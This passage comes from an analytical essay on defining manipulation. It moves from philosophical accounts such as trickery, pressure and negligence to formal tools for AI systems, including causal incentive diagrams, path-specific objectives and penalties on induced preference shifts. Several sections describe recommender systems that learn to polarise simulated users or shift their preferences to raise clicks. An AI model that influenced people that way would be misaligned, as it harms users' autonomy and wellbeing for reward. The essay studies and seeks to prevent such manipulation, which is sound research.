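Comparing a person with herself is more promising. If she regularly accepts offers at midnight that she refuses at every other time of day, a company could detect the pattern and a regulator could forbid the company to exploit it. This would work reasonably well for tiredness, grief and craving. But people also depart from their usual choices when they learn something new, and the comparison would miss a constant fault, such as always feeling too guilty. An auditor could use these statistics to decide where to look, but she would still need to judge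 which departures were lapses and which habits were faults.

Barnhill's reference to self-interest adds another value choice. She added it because of an invented case in which the political adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that tough-looking decisions, such as invading Iraq, will help him win re-election. Rove is encouraging excessive self-interest, and so moving Bush away from an ideal, but Barnhill thinks this looks like ordinary political advice. She therefore restricts manipulation to making people fall short of ideals in ways that are typically not in their interest, or are unlikely to be in their interest in the present context.

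The definition includes the word "typically" because people can manipulate someone for that person's own good, as when a nurse flirts with a stubborn heart patient to get him to take his medicine. Applying the definition requires a theory of self-interest and a decision about which situations to count when judging what typically serves it.

### Pressure and acting against one's own judgement

Nagging doesn't fit these accounts well, because a nagger need not create any false belief or inappropriate feeling. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She isn't convinced that she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. Pressure accounts define manipulation as giving someone more to lose by refusing, without going as far as coercion.

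This looks like something one could measure. If *c* is the cost that the influencer adds to refusing, manipulation would be the region

0 < *c* < *c**,

where *c** is the point at which coercion begins. Both ends of the range cause problems. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver place coercion at the point where the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them, so their *c** depends on a model of rationality. At the lower end, a shop whose sale ends on Friday adds a cost to refusing today, and so does a friend who will be honestly disappointed. Rudinow would count pressure only when the influencer aims it at a weakness that is supposed to make the target unable to resist, which brings back the question of what a weakness is.

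Most of these writers claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, since it obviously doesn't describe what Iago does. That leaves it unclear what pressure and trickery have in common. Noggle answers with his Mistake Account, which he had put forward by 2020 and defended in a book in 2025. He argues that manipulative pressure works by getting the target to act akratically, or against her own better judgement. He counts this as a mistake, as he does the faulty state of mind that a tricked person adopts, so on his account manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake.

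In cases of pressure, the Mistake Account comes close to being value-light. Two patients might both agree to an operation after ten days of nagging. One has decided that the operation is worth having for some peace. The other still thinks she should refuse, but signs the form anyway. Only the second has acted akratically, meaning against her own best judgement. To classify them, an investigator needs to know what each patient judged best and what she did, and must assume that people should act on their own best judgement. The investigator doesn't need a view about what the patients ought to value or how they ought to weigh evidence. However, the account's treatment of trickery still needs standards for beliefs and emotions.

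But pressure often works on people who aren't akratic. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a horrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If she believes him, eating it is probably the best thing she can do, by her own judgement and anyone else's.

Noggle might say that Mark has coerced her, or that she has made some other mistake, such as feeling responsible for what he does to himself. The second reply requires a view about how responsible she ought to feel, which the norm about following one's own judgement doesn't provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also leaves open whether pressure works through akrasia, citing Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book on the point. The debate continues in the Journal of Practical Ethics, whose *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) includes a new statement of the Mistake Account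 by Noggle and an article by Cohen on the moral status of manipulation.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk thinks trickery accounts are wrong to require an intention to lead someone astray. A school cafeteria manager who gives the healthy food the best position wants pupils to eat it. He doesn't want them to reason badly about lunch, but he accepts it as a side effect if they do. Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of negligence. The manager is negligent because he doesn't choose his method for its potential to reveal reasons to the pupils.

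The definition easily handles nagging and Mark's threat. It also covers a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives good arguments for protecting it because they win votes. Her audience hears real reasons and responds to them properly, but she would have used bad arguments just as readily if they had worked better.

A person can be negligent without meaning to be, so Klenk's account allows for unintentional manipulation. This makes it easier to apply to AI. Suppose a system drafts many messages to a patient and sends the one most likely to get her consent. An investigator could test for carelessness about truth without a theory of reasoning, by giving the system pairs of messages with the same predicted effect, one true and one false. If it chooses true and false messages equally often, it is careless about truth.

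Klenk's account is about more than truth, however. "Your neighbour had this operation last year" may be true and persuasive but give the patient almost no reason to have the operation. To test whether the system is careless about reasons, the investigator must first label the messages that contain one. Klenk's account therefore still needs a standard, though a less demanding one than Noggle's. The investigator must know what counts as a reason for the patient, but not how much weight she should give it or how frightened she should be.

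The account seems too broad in places. In one of Barnhill's examples, someone asks for a date in a cute, flirtatious way. People rarely flirt in order to reveal reasons, but most wouldn't call all flirting manipulation. The account would also make a maths tutor negligent if it selected exercises purely because they raise test scores, even if those exercises happened to explain the material very well. Klenk could accept this verdict, since the tutor resembles his politician, and the company could respond by training the tutor to select exercises for understanding.

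Klenk's test can also classify identical messages differently, depending on the speaker's reason for sending them. An adviser who quotes a hospital's infection rate is manipulating if he does so only because a rival hospital pays him to, but not if he does so because patients ought to know it. An automatic check of the text alone could not distinguish the two cases.

### Doing without a strict definition

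Since every account so far gets some cases wrong, perhaps no definition will get them all right. Felicia Ackerman suspects that "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness", meaning that many conditions bear on whether the word applies, but no sharp rule determines which combinations are enough. Barnhill lists sixteen of Ackerman's conditions, including shrewdness, ulterior motives, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses. Barnhill finds the view tempting and says she will adopt it if critics produce enough counterexamples to her own account.

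Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, says that philosophers lack a broad theory of manipulation and offers one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, his theory has no strict definition at its centre. Cohen thinks that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing the influencer as operating a person like a mechanism. How apt this metaphor is depends on several features, including whether the influence exploits psychological vulnerabilities, lacks transparency, has effects the target doesn't want, or departs from what one would expect in the situation. Most of these features come in degrees, so manipulation has no clear boundary.

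A developer could turn a view like this into a score for each message *m*:

score(*m*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*m*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*m*),

where each *f* measures a feature and each *w* is its weight, and could block messages above some threshold. Transparency is fairly easy to measure with the disclosure comparison. Exploiting a vulnerability is not, for the reasons already given. The weights and the threshold are further value choices. If the developer instead trains a classifier on examples that people have labelled, nobody has to write the weights down, but they will reflect the labellers' opinions about good and bad reasoning.

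Even a high score might not justify blocking a message. Cohen says that calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go more smoothly is manipulation, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

Other philosophers focus more on whether anyone needs a definition than on whether one exists. Sophie Gibert argues that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without one. Barnhill suggested in 2022 that, for many practical purposes, it is better to identify the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable.

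An AI developer who followed this advice would replace the ban on manipulation with several narrower rules. These could forbid false statements, limit how often the system repeats a request after a refusal, and require it to disclose who is paying for its advice. People could apply these rules with little or no theory of good reasoning, and could debate each one on its merits.

Rules of this kind work less well for emotions. In two cases from Barnhill, a father named Mike spends a weekend making his daughter Janice feel guilty. In the first, she has booked a holiday in Brazil, and he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, so she cancels. In the second, she has embezzled money from her employer, and he keeps telling her that it was wrong and that she should return it, so she returns the money.

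Barnhill regards only the first as manipulation. She supposes that Mike's real objection to the holiday is its cost, so a rule against hidden motives would cover him. It would not cover a father who was sincerely frightened and knowingly made his daughter feel guiltier than she should. A rule against repeatedly provoking guilt would cover that father, but it would also cover the one who wants the stolen money returned. To forbid only the frightened father's behaviour, the developer has to say how guilty Janice ought to feel in each case.

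## What can an AI system's incentives show about manipulation?

An auditor who can't say how guilty Janice ought to feel can still ask what an AI system stands to gain from her guilt. If a system gets more reward when people feel, believe or want certain things, and its output affects whether they do, the auditor has reason for concern even before judging those people's reasoning. Causal influence diagrams formalize this idea.

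### What counts as an incentive

Suppose that a system makes the decision *a*, which maximises its expected utility, and that this leaves the user in the state *x*(*a*). Now imagine that the system still makes decision *a*, but the user ends up in the state *x*(*d*) that some other decision *d* would have produced. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on the user's state by comparing the system's expected utility *U* in the two cases. The incentive exists if

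*U*(*a*, *x*(*d*)) ≠ *U*(*a*, *x*(*a*)).

The comparison isolates the part of the decision's effect that passes through the user's state. If a post earns clicks only because it is funny, regardless of the user's state, the two sides are equal. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier version of the theory, in which the two sides must differ under every optimal policy, in at least one situation the system might face and for at least one alternative *d*.

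The system must also be able to cause the change. Under an older definition, which Carey and colleagues wanted to improve on, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if none of its moves could do so.

Often no numbers are needed to rule an incentive out. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to utility:

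decision → … → *X* → … → utility.

The choice of a whole policy can count as the single decision, so the result also covers systems that act many times.

The incentive requires a path from the decision through *X* to utility, because otherwise either the decision can't affect *X* or *X* can't affect utility. To prove the converse, Carey and colleagues take any diagram with such a path and let every variable on it copy the one before, with values of 0 or 1, while everything else is 0. The system's best decision is then 1, which gives it a utility of 1. If *X* took the value it would have had under decision 0, utility would drop to 0, so the incentive exists.

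The word "admits" makes this a weak claim. A path means that some set of numbers would produce an incentive, and the real numbers may be different. If users clicked equally often whatever their opinions, a diagram with an arrow from opinions to clicks would still admit an incentive that didn't exist. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the criterion doesn't measure an incentive's strength, and that the analyst must already know what causes what. The absence of a path is more informative because, if the diagram is right, it rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are.

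### Rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks

The full diagram for Everitt and colleagues' recommender separates the user's original opinions from her opinions after seeing the posts. No path runs from the posts to her original opinions, so the recommender can't have an incentive to control those. But her later opinions lie on the path from posts to clicks. For instance, if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict, the recommender might gain clicks by showing her posts that stir up strong emotions.

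The paper's remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of her actual clicks. The posts would still affect her, but the recommender would gain nothing from that effect. It would still have an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it would keep choosing posts that suit her.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked on. A model trained on long sessions might learn how earlier posts affect later clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone.

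Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, raise a different problem, in which a user could become interested in politics for her own reasons while a recommender relying on an old model of her keeps showing her very little political content. Updating the model would help her, but designers would then need a way to separate changes in her interests that the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway.

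### The same numbers with a different label

A hypothetical recommender can show a user either a neutral post or an outrage post today, and has one more chance to get a click later. The outrage post is slightly less likely to get a click today, but it changes the user so that she is more likely to click later.

| | Click now | Click later | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
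| Outrage post | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A system that plans ahead shows the outrage post. We can check for an incentive by keeping that post but putting the user in the state the neutral post would have left her in. The expected total is then 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 clicks instead of 1.2, so 0.3 expected clicks come from changing her. Under the predicted-clicks objective, the outrage post would score 0.9, so the system would choose the neutral one.

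Planning matters here because the change in the user pays off only later. If the system multiplies the value of the later click by γ, it prefers the outrage post when

0.4 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ,

that is, when γ is above one third. A system that counted only the first click would show the neutral post.

*MONA* (2025) uses the path criterion to prove a more general result. An ordinary reinforcement-learning system, which learns to maximise its total reward over time, has a control incentive over the immediate result of an action and every later state, while a system optimised one step at a time has one over only the immediate result. The method in *MONA* adds a reward based on an overseer's approval, which takes longer-term effects into account. If the task involves people, the overseer has to decide which lasting changes in them are welcome.

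The example could use a short maths lesson instead of the outrage post, with all the numbers unchanged. Slightly fewer people click on the lesson than on the neutral post, but it gets them interested in maths, and they click more often later. The graph is the same, 0.3 of a click still comes from changing the user, and the system has the same incentive as before. Nothing in the definition or the criterion differs between the lesson and the outrage post, so neither can distinguish teaching from manipulation.

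The predicted-clicks remedy can't distinguish them either. It scores the lesson at 0.9 and the neutral post at 1.0 because it ignores any taste the user didn't already have. So the change that protects her from outrage would also stop a tutor from teaching her.

### Choosing the variables

The numbers in the table and the arrows in a diagram require only a descriptive model of the person. But someone has to choose the variables, and this choice can determine the result.

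Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. A recommender that stores only clicks has identical records for both students, although Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A diagram containing only those records would have no node for a user's interests, and every path in it would look like ordinary, intended recommendation. Once the analyst adds a node for these hidden interests, a path appears from the recommender's decision through the user's interests to the recommender's reward.

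Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive to influence a variable means little in practice if variables act as proxies for each other. Suppose designers remove a system's incentive to change users' political opinions but leave one to make users angry. If anger pushes people towards more extreme opinions, the system may change their opinions anyway.

Someone must also decide which incentives matter. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence. They suggest that a person's political beliefs might qualify. Designers may have no defensible ranking of political views, and it may be unethical to write one down. Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives, which are meant to remove the system's incentive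 to influence such views rather than reward it for encouraging the right ones.

This replaces a hard value judgement with an easier one. The designers of a maths tutor wouldn't need a theory of good reasoning to include the pupil's self-esteem in the delicate state and leave out her beliefs about maths.

However, a list of delicate variables distinguishes only between topics, so it can't separate good methods of influence from bad ones. A sound argument and a frightening image can both change a voter's mind about immigration, and a designer who protects the voter's opinion removes the system's incentive to use either. The designer could instead draw two paths to that opinion, one through the voter's understanding of the evidence and one through fear, and forbid only the second. This rule wouldn't need a standard of reasoning, because psychologists can measure fear without saying how much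 is appropriate. But it would also forbid the warning pictures on cigarette packets, and an exception for appropriate fear would require the standard of reasoning that the diagram had avoided.

### Counting all incentivised influence

One response is to count all intentional influence as manipulation, without trying to separate good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues call this a "conservative approach" and attribute it to Kasirzadeh and Evans and to *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020).

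The attribution fits Kasirzadeh and Evans better. They describe "user tampering" as manipulating a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement, but define it without reference to harm. Tampering is learnable if influencing the user's hidden interests would help the recommender obtain reward. The recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences. A good maths tutor would meet both conditions, although the paper is about news and social media and doesn't propose applying them to tutors.

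Krueger and colleagues do not seem to hold the view, even though David Krueger co-wrote both papers. They study any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as the people who use it. They say such changes can be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer, and they don't want to prevent good arguments or evidence from changing people's preferences. They favor managing incentives because designers can't list every bad strategy in advance, but can discourage a whole class of strategies at once by removing or hiding an incentive.

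An incentive to manipulate is a useful warning sign. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a simple reinforcement-learning system that made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One left-wing user began with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing articles, and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans also programmed the simulated users to become more attached to their own side after seeing articles from the opposing side. The system learned to work out users' politics first, then show them mostly articles from the opposing side, which they rarely clicked on. It finally showed them articles from their own side, which they now clicked on more often.

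The trained recommender treated left-wing and right-wing users symmetrically, and used the same strategy on types of user it had not met in training. It left centrists alone because it could not usefully polarise them. A crude policy that made random recommendations for a while and then stuck with the most popular source earned similar rewards, but repeated training still produced the polarising policy. The simulated users were designed to be polarisable, so the experiment is not evidence that real people respond this way. It shows that a learning algorithm can find and use a path of this kind when one exists, and the diagram contained the path before any training.

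Good behaviour in testing may not show that an incentive is gone. Krueger and colleagues distinguish incentives that are merely present from revealed ones, which the system would learn to act on with enough training. In one of their tests, a system predicts two random quantities, and its best honest guess for both is zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other less variable and so easier to predict in future.

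Systems trained in the ordinary way passed this test. But when the researchers added an outer process that repeatedly copied the best-performing systems, some began to make the false guess, although the measure of performance hadn't changed. In a simulated news recommender, the same process led to earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. Moving systems between separate copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit later from changes they had caused, solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

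It would be reasonable, then, to require extra checks wherever a diagram shows an incentive on a delicate part of a person's state. Treating the incentive as proof of manipulation would do much more harm, because it would also count acceptable influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that many such systems are useful because they do. Someone might even ask a recommender to get her more interested in maths, and the diagram would have the same arrows whether or not she had consented.

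As a compromise, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that preferences naturally change but caps how much a system may shift them, both in any single step and in total over a period. These caps don't separate honest influence from deception. A patient tutor could stay within them, but so could a liar whose lies had small effects, and one excellent lesson that won a pupil over to maths might exceed them.

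### Incentive without manipulation, manipulation without incentive

The tutor example shows that a system can have an incentive to influence someone, and act on it, without manipulating them. A system may also fail to act on such an incentive for lack of data, training or capacity, as Carroll and colleagues note. Even a perfect planner may have an incentive it never acts on. Suppose the outrage post raises the probability of a later click only to 0.55. Its total is then 0.95, so the best policy is to show the neutral post and leave the user as she is. The incentive still exists by definition, because the system would do better if it could show the neutral post to a user who was already outraged, for a total of 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05.

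An incentive also depends on the situation, not on the policy a system adopts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who prefers either comedy or drama and will watch anything that suits her preference or is addictive. A recommender rewarded for watch-time does equally well if it always satisfies her preference or always shows her addictive content. Ward and colleagues call the first policy helpful and the second manipulative, but the recommender has an incentive to control whether she watches in both cases. Their definition of intention has the same path criterion, so finding a path doesn't establish what a system intends either.

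Manipulation can also happen without an incentive. Suppose a developer rewards a medical chatbot for matching transcripts of human advisers, some of whom told patients that a 90% survival rate was 99%. The chatbot's answer affects what a patient believes, but her belief doesn't affect its score, so the chatbot has no instrumental control incentive on her belief. It may still tell her the falsehood. Carroll and colleagues mention this kind of imitation as one way language models could come to manipulate people.

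Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system with no incentive to influence a delicate state may still change it systematically as a side effect. They argue that removing the incentive makes the system safe only if the state is also "stable", meaning that unmotivated influence is unlikely to do much harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. People's political beliefs may be stable in this way, since most of us are influenced from many directions and can think critically about those influences. But the researchers offer no way to prove that a state is stable, and call this an open challenge.

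The path criterion also has no fixed result for the earlier test cases, because the result depends on what the adviser gains. If he cares only about money and earns a bonus for every operation, he has an incentive to change the patient's mind, whether he quotes a true statistic, lies or nags. If he earns a flat salary instead, he has no such incentive, even when he lies.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a rival definition that includes side effects. It represents a person's wants as a reward function that can change over time. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every optimal policy for that objective makes her wants develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

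Each definition can identify an incentive where the other does not. When outrage raises the later click probability only to 0.55, the system has an incentive under Everitt and colleagues' definition but not under the rival one, provided that the neutral post affects the user's wants just as inaction would. If all the most popular posts happened to make users more impatient, and the system gained nothing from their impatience, it would have an incentive only under the rival definition. That result is closer to what those users would probably complain about. But the rival definition depends on what "doing nothing" means, which is unclear for a news feed because it has to show its posts in some order.

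## Can a baseline of natural change replace a standard of good reasoning?

People's opinions and tastes change whether or not an AI system is involved. A definition of manipulation could therefore treat influence as suspect when it makes someone's opinions or tastes change differently from how they otherwise would have. To apply this definition, an auditor has to predict how the person would have changed without the influence, but doesn't have to judge whether either way of changing is reasonable. If a teenager would have lost interest in football anyway, a recommender that gradually stops showing him football isn't suspect under this definition.

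### Leaving the delicate state out of the score

Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022, build this comparison into the quantity that a system learns to maximise. The designers first divide the environment into a delicate part *z*, such as a user's preferences, and a robust part, which the system may influence freely. They then choose a default action *ā* and work out the value *z*(*ā*) that the delicate state would take after it. Finally, they score each available action *a* by the utility it would bring if it had its usual effects on everything else but left the delicate state at that default value:

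score(*a*) = E[*U*(*a*, *z*(*ā*))].

An ordinary system maximises E[*U*(*a*, *z*(*a*))], so any useful change in the user raises its score. Such a change adds nothing to the path-specific score, because none of the system's actions can alter *z*(*ā*). In the click illustration, with the neutral post as the default, the outrage post again scores 0.9 and loses to the neutral post, which scores 1.0.

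Rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks is a special case of this method, in which the designers assume the user stays in her original state. They can instead simulate how she would change under a policy they trust, or apply a rule about how such states usually develop. Both alternatives allow for natural change, so if a user's interest in politics is growing for reasons of her own, the system can show her more politics.

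In one of the paper's examples, a software agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him. If the designers mark his position as delicate and fix it at "on the path" in the agent's calculation, the agent calculates that the short way is worth nothing, so it takes the long way.

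However, if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent does take the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often what designers want. It also means that a recommender with no incentive to outrage a user could still take advantage of her outrage if something else caused it.

The researchers also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. The researchers treated these interests as delicate but let the system build users' loyalty to the platform. Every version of the method slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused a little.

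A path-specific objective therefore removes one incentive to change people, but they may still change in ways they otherwise would not have. The objective is also hard to calculate, because experiments alone cannot measure effects that extend over more than one step. For those effects, designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

### Penalising departures from natural change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes penalising departures from the baseline of natural change. The method starts from records of which posts a recommender showed and which ones users chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from her history, and an assumed rule about how people choose turns that estimate into a prediction of her next click. Once the predictions fit the records, designers can simulate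 how her preferences would develop under a recommender they haven't yet released.

The researchers also need to know how a user's preferences would have developed naturally. The paper's ideal is a user who has access to all the available content, can process it, and fully controls how her own preferences change. Nobody has data on such a person, so the researchers approximate this ideal with a recommender that shows random posts.

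They represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers *u*ₜ and the post she chooses as another list *x*ₜ. The value of the post to her is the product *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ. The penalised system then maximises the sum over time of

*u*ₜ · *x*ₜ + *u*₀ · *x*ₜ + *u*ₜ(random) · *x*ₜ.

The first term scores each post by the user's preferences at that moment, the second by her initial preferences, and the third by the preferences she would have developed if shown random posts. A system that greatly changes its users' preferences can do very well on the first term and badly on the other two.

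The experiments used simulated users whose preferences tended to move towards whatever was convenient to like given the available posts. The results below are for systems trained with full knowledge of these users. Small discrepancies in the totals come from rounding.

| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
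| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term system without a penalty pushed users' preferences into one small region of the space of possible preferences. Users ended up engaged, but its posts had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences or by those they would have developed naturally. The penalty corrected most of this and reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight.

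The total in the last row is high partly because the penalised system learned to maximise it. The result shows that the training works, but it can't show that users are better off unless their initial and natural preferences are good standards for judging what happens to them.

A real company would have to estimate its users' preferences. When the researchers trained and evaluated systems with their learned model, the penalised system still scored higher. But the model estimated the unpenalised system's total at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. An auditor who relied on these estimates would have ranked the two systems correctly but badly underestimated how far the worse one had changed people. The researchers describe the work as a first step, and they set up the simulation so that a long-term system would benefit from manipulation.

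Micah Carroll and two of his co-authors returned to the problem in 2024 in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The paper considers eight possible objectives, one of them based on natural preferences, and finds faults in all eight. One fault in the objective based on natural preferences is that a system following it can still push someone off his natural course. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he never acts on it, and he would dislike the life if he became one. Left alone, he would keep the ambition, so a system that judges by his natural preferences will push him into poetry and make him miserable.

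A stricter objective forbids the system from altering the course of a person's preferences at all. Under this objective, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of the paper's examples.

The paper also proposes allowing influence only if the person would rate the system's policy at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have. This would permit a maths tutor whose pupil would be glad of the lessons whether or not she came to love maths. But it would rule out the tutor if the pupil would object in even one possible state of mind, which again may leave inaction as the only option.

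### Comparing a person's values with and without the system

Research on corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction from people, has produced a formula that makes the comparison with inaction part of the definition of manipulation. Let π be the system's policy, π₀ a policy of doing nothing, and P(*V* | π) the probability of each set of values that the person might have under π. Then

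manipulation(π) = (1 + loss of power) / sim(P(*V* | π), P(*V* | π₀)) − 1.

The similarity term is 1 when the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as their overlap disappears. "Loss of power" is the amount by which the system reduces the person's ability to get what she values through her own actions, or zero if the system increases that ability. A policy gets a score of 0 if it changes neither her values nor her power.

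Suppose a pupil has a 50% chance of coming to value maths if her AI tutor does nothing and an 80% chance if it teaches her. Measured by the overlap between the two distributions, their similarity is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The tutor's score is then 1/0.7 − 1, or about 0.43, even if the pupil has lost no power. The proposal concedes this, calling the measure crude and accepting that it would discourage a system from even talking to someone about the history of philosophy.

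The power term might still separate the tutor from a liar. False beliefs make a person's actions serve her values less well, so a lie could score higher than an honest lesson that changed her values by the same amount. But measuring this requires knowing which values her actions are supposed to serve, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that her behaviour doesn't reveal those values without further assumptions.

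Another difficulty is that the formula judges the system against whatever would have happened without it. If a cult would have recruited a user, a system that warned her off would make her values less like those she would have had under inaction, which would raise its score. The system might match the baseline more closely by recruiting her itself. And if the system did nothing, its owner would probably replace it, so the baseline would include the replacement's influence on her.

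One possible fix is to imagine that the system does nothing for a single minute. The person's values after that minute would be almost the same as they are now, so the system would be free to help her resist the cult. But this baseline would probably miss slow influence, because a change too small to notice in any one minute could become large over several years.

### Counting only changes for the worse

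The tutor and the system that warns about the cult score badly because the formula measures how far a person has moved, whatever the direction. One could count only the changes that leave her worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, offer a definition that could be used for this, although their paper is about harm in general. If an action leads to the outcome *y*, its harm is the expected value of

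max(0, *U*(*y**) − *U*(*y*)),

where *U* is the person's utility and *y** is the outcome that a default action would have produced in the same circumstances.

They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, since everyone who dies would have died anyway. Half of the patients the second kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

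Survival rates don't reveal this difference, and opinion surveys might not either. Two news feeds might each leave the same share of users in favour of a policy as random posts would, even if one changed nobody's mind and the other converted equal numbers of people in each direction. To tell them apart, an auditor needs a causal model of how particular users would have reacted to random posts. Such a model is hard to build, but it only has to describe how users react, not how they should reason.

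If manipulation were defined as counterfactual harm, a good maths tutor would not count as a manipulator, but someone whose false survival rate led a patient into a disastrous operation would. But the definition fails in other cases. A nurse who flirts with a heart patient to get him to take his medicine manipulates him, but probably does him good. A patient who changes hospitals because an adviser tells her a true infection rate may die from a surgeon's mistake at the new one. The adviser has then harmed her in the counterfactual sense without manipulating her. Harm could still be an extra condition in a definition of manipulation, but anyone who added it would have to deny that people can manipulate someone for her own good.

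The condition also requires the person's utility function. If an influence has changed what she wants, somebody has to decide whether to judge the result by her old preferences or her new ones.

Richens and colleagues leave the default action to whoever applies the definition, and their examples show that this choice can decide whether an action counts as harm. A passer-by who doesn't treat a dying patient has not harmed him, because the obvious default is to do nothing. A doctor who does the same has harmed him if clinical guidelines required her to give the first treatment, because that treatment is now the default. In both examples the default reflects what the passer-by or doctor was expected to do. That expectation is a norm about conduct rather than about how the patient ought to reason, but it is certainly a value judgement.

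*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) presents a rival definition whose causal models include a default level of utility. The result therefore depends on a judgement about how well off a person should be by default.

The baseline also depends on what others would have done. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs even if Alice had done nothing, so comparing the two outcomes shows no harm. The same comparison could excuse a recommender that radicalised a user whom a rival platform would have radicalised anyway. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by holding Eve's behaviour fixed and counting only the direct effect of Alice's theft.

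They don't think this comparison is always right. In one of their cases, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death. The causal models are identical, but intuitively Alice harms Bob only in the first case. They conclude that the direct comparison is right for the theft and the total comparison for the shooting. An AI adviser might exaggerate a danger to keep a user away from a fraudster. The causal diagram doesn't show whether this is more like the theft or the shooting, so a person has to decide.

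### What the baseline assumes

None of these methods contains a rule about how much weight to give a piece of evidence or how frightened a patient should be. Once somebody has chosen the delicate state and the default, an auditor with a good predictive model could apply the methods without a theory of good reasoning. To that extent, the baseline does what its supporters want.

Choosing the default is a separate problem, as the case of the 90% survival rate shows. Whichever figure is the default, survival or mortality, giving the patient the other one moves them away from it. A medical board might sensibly require advisers to give both figures, presumably because patients decide better with both. The board would then have used a standard of good reasoning to choose the baseline.

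The ideal behind natural preference shifts is also someone who forms preferences well, a user who has taken in everything available and controls her own development. Random posts are a substitute for this ideal that an engineer can simulate. Without the ideal, it is unclear why their effect should serve as the baseline. In the simulation, random posts also moved users, towards the region opposite the one favoured by the systems trained without a penalty.

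The choice of default can reverse a system's behaviour. In the click illustration, a calm user is more likely to click on a neutral post than on an outrage post. Suppose the reverse is true of an outraged user. A system that judges posts by a user's natural preferences will show her neutral posts if the default feed would have left her calm, and outrage posts if it would have left her outraged. If the default is "whatever she would have used instead", the posts she sees depend on how a competitor runs its business.

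Natural change in a person's beliefs may also come from other manipulators. In the experiment that Bengio and colleagues report, conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, which moved them away from where they would otherwise have gone. Some participants may have got those beliefs from people who deceived them, and a baseline of natural change would protect the results of that deception. The designers could remove other people's manipulation from the baseline, but they would need a definition of manipulation to do it.

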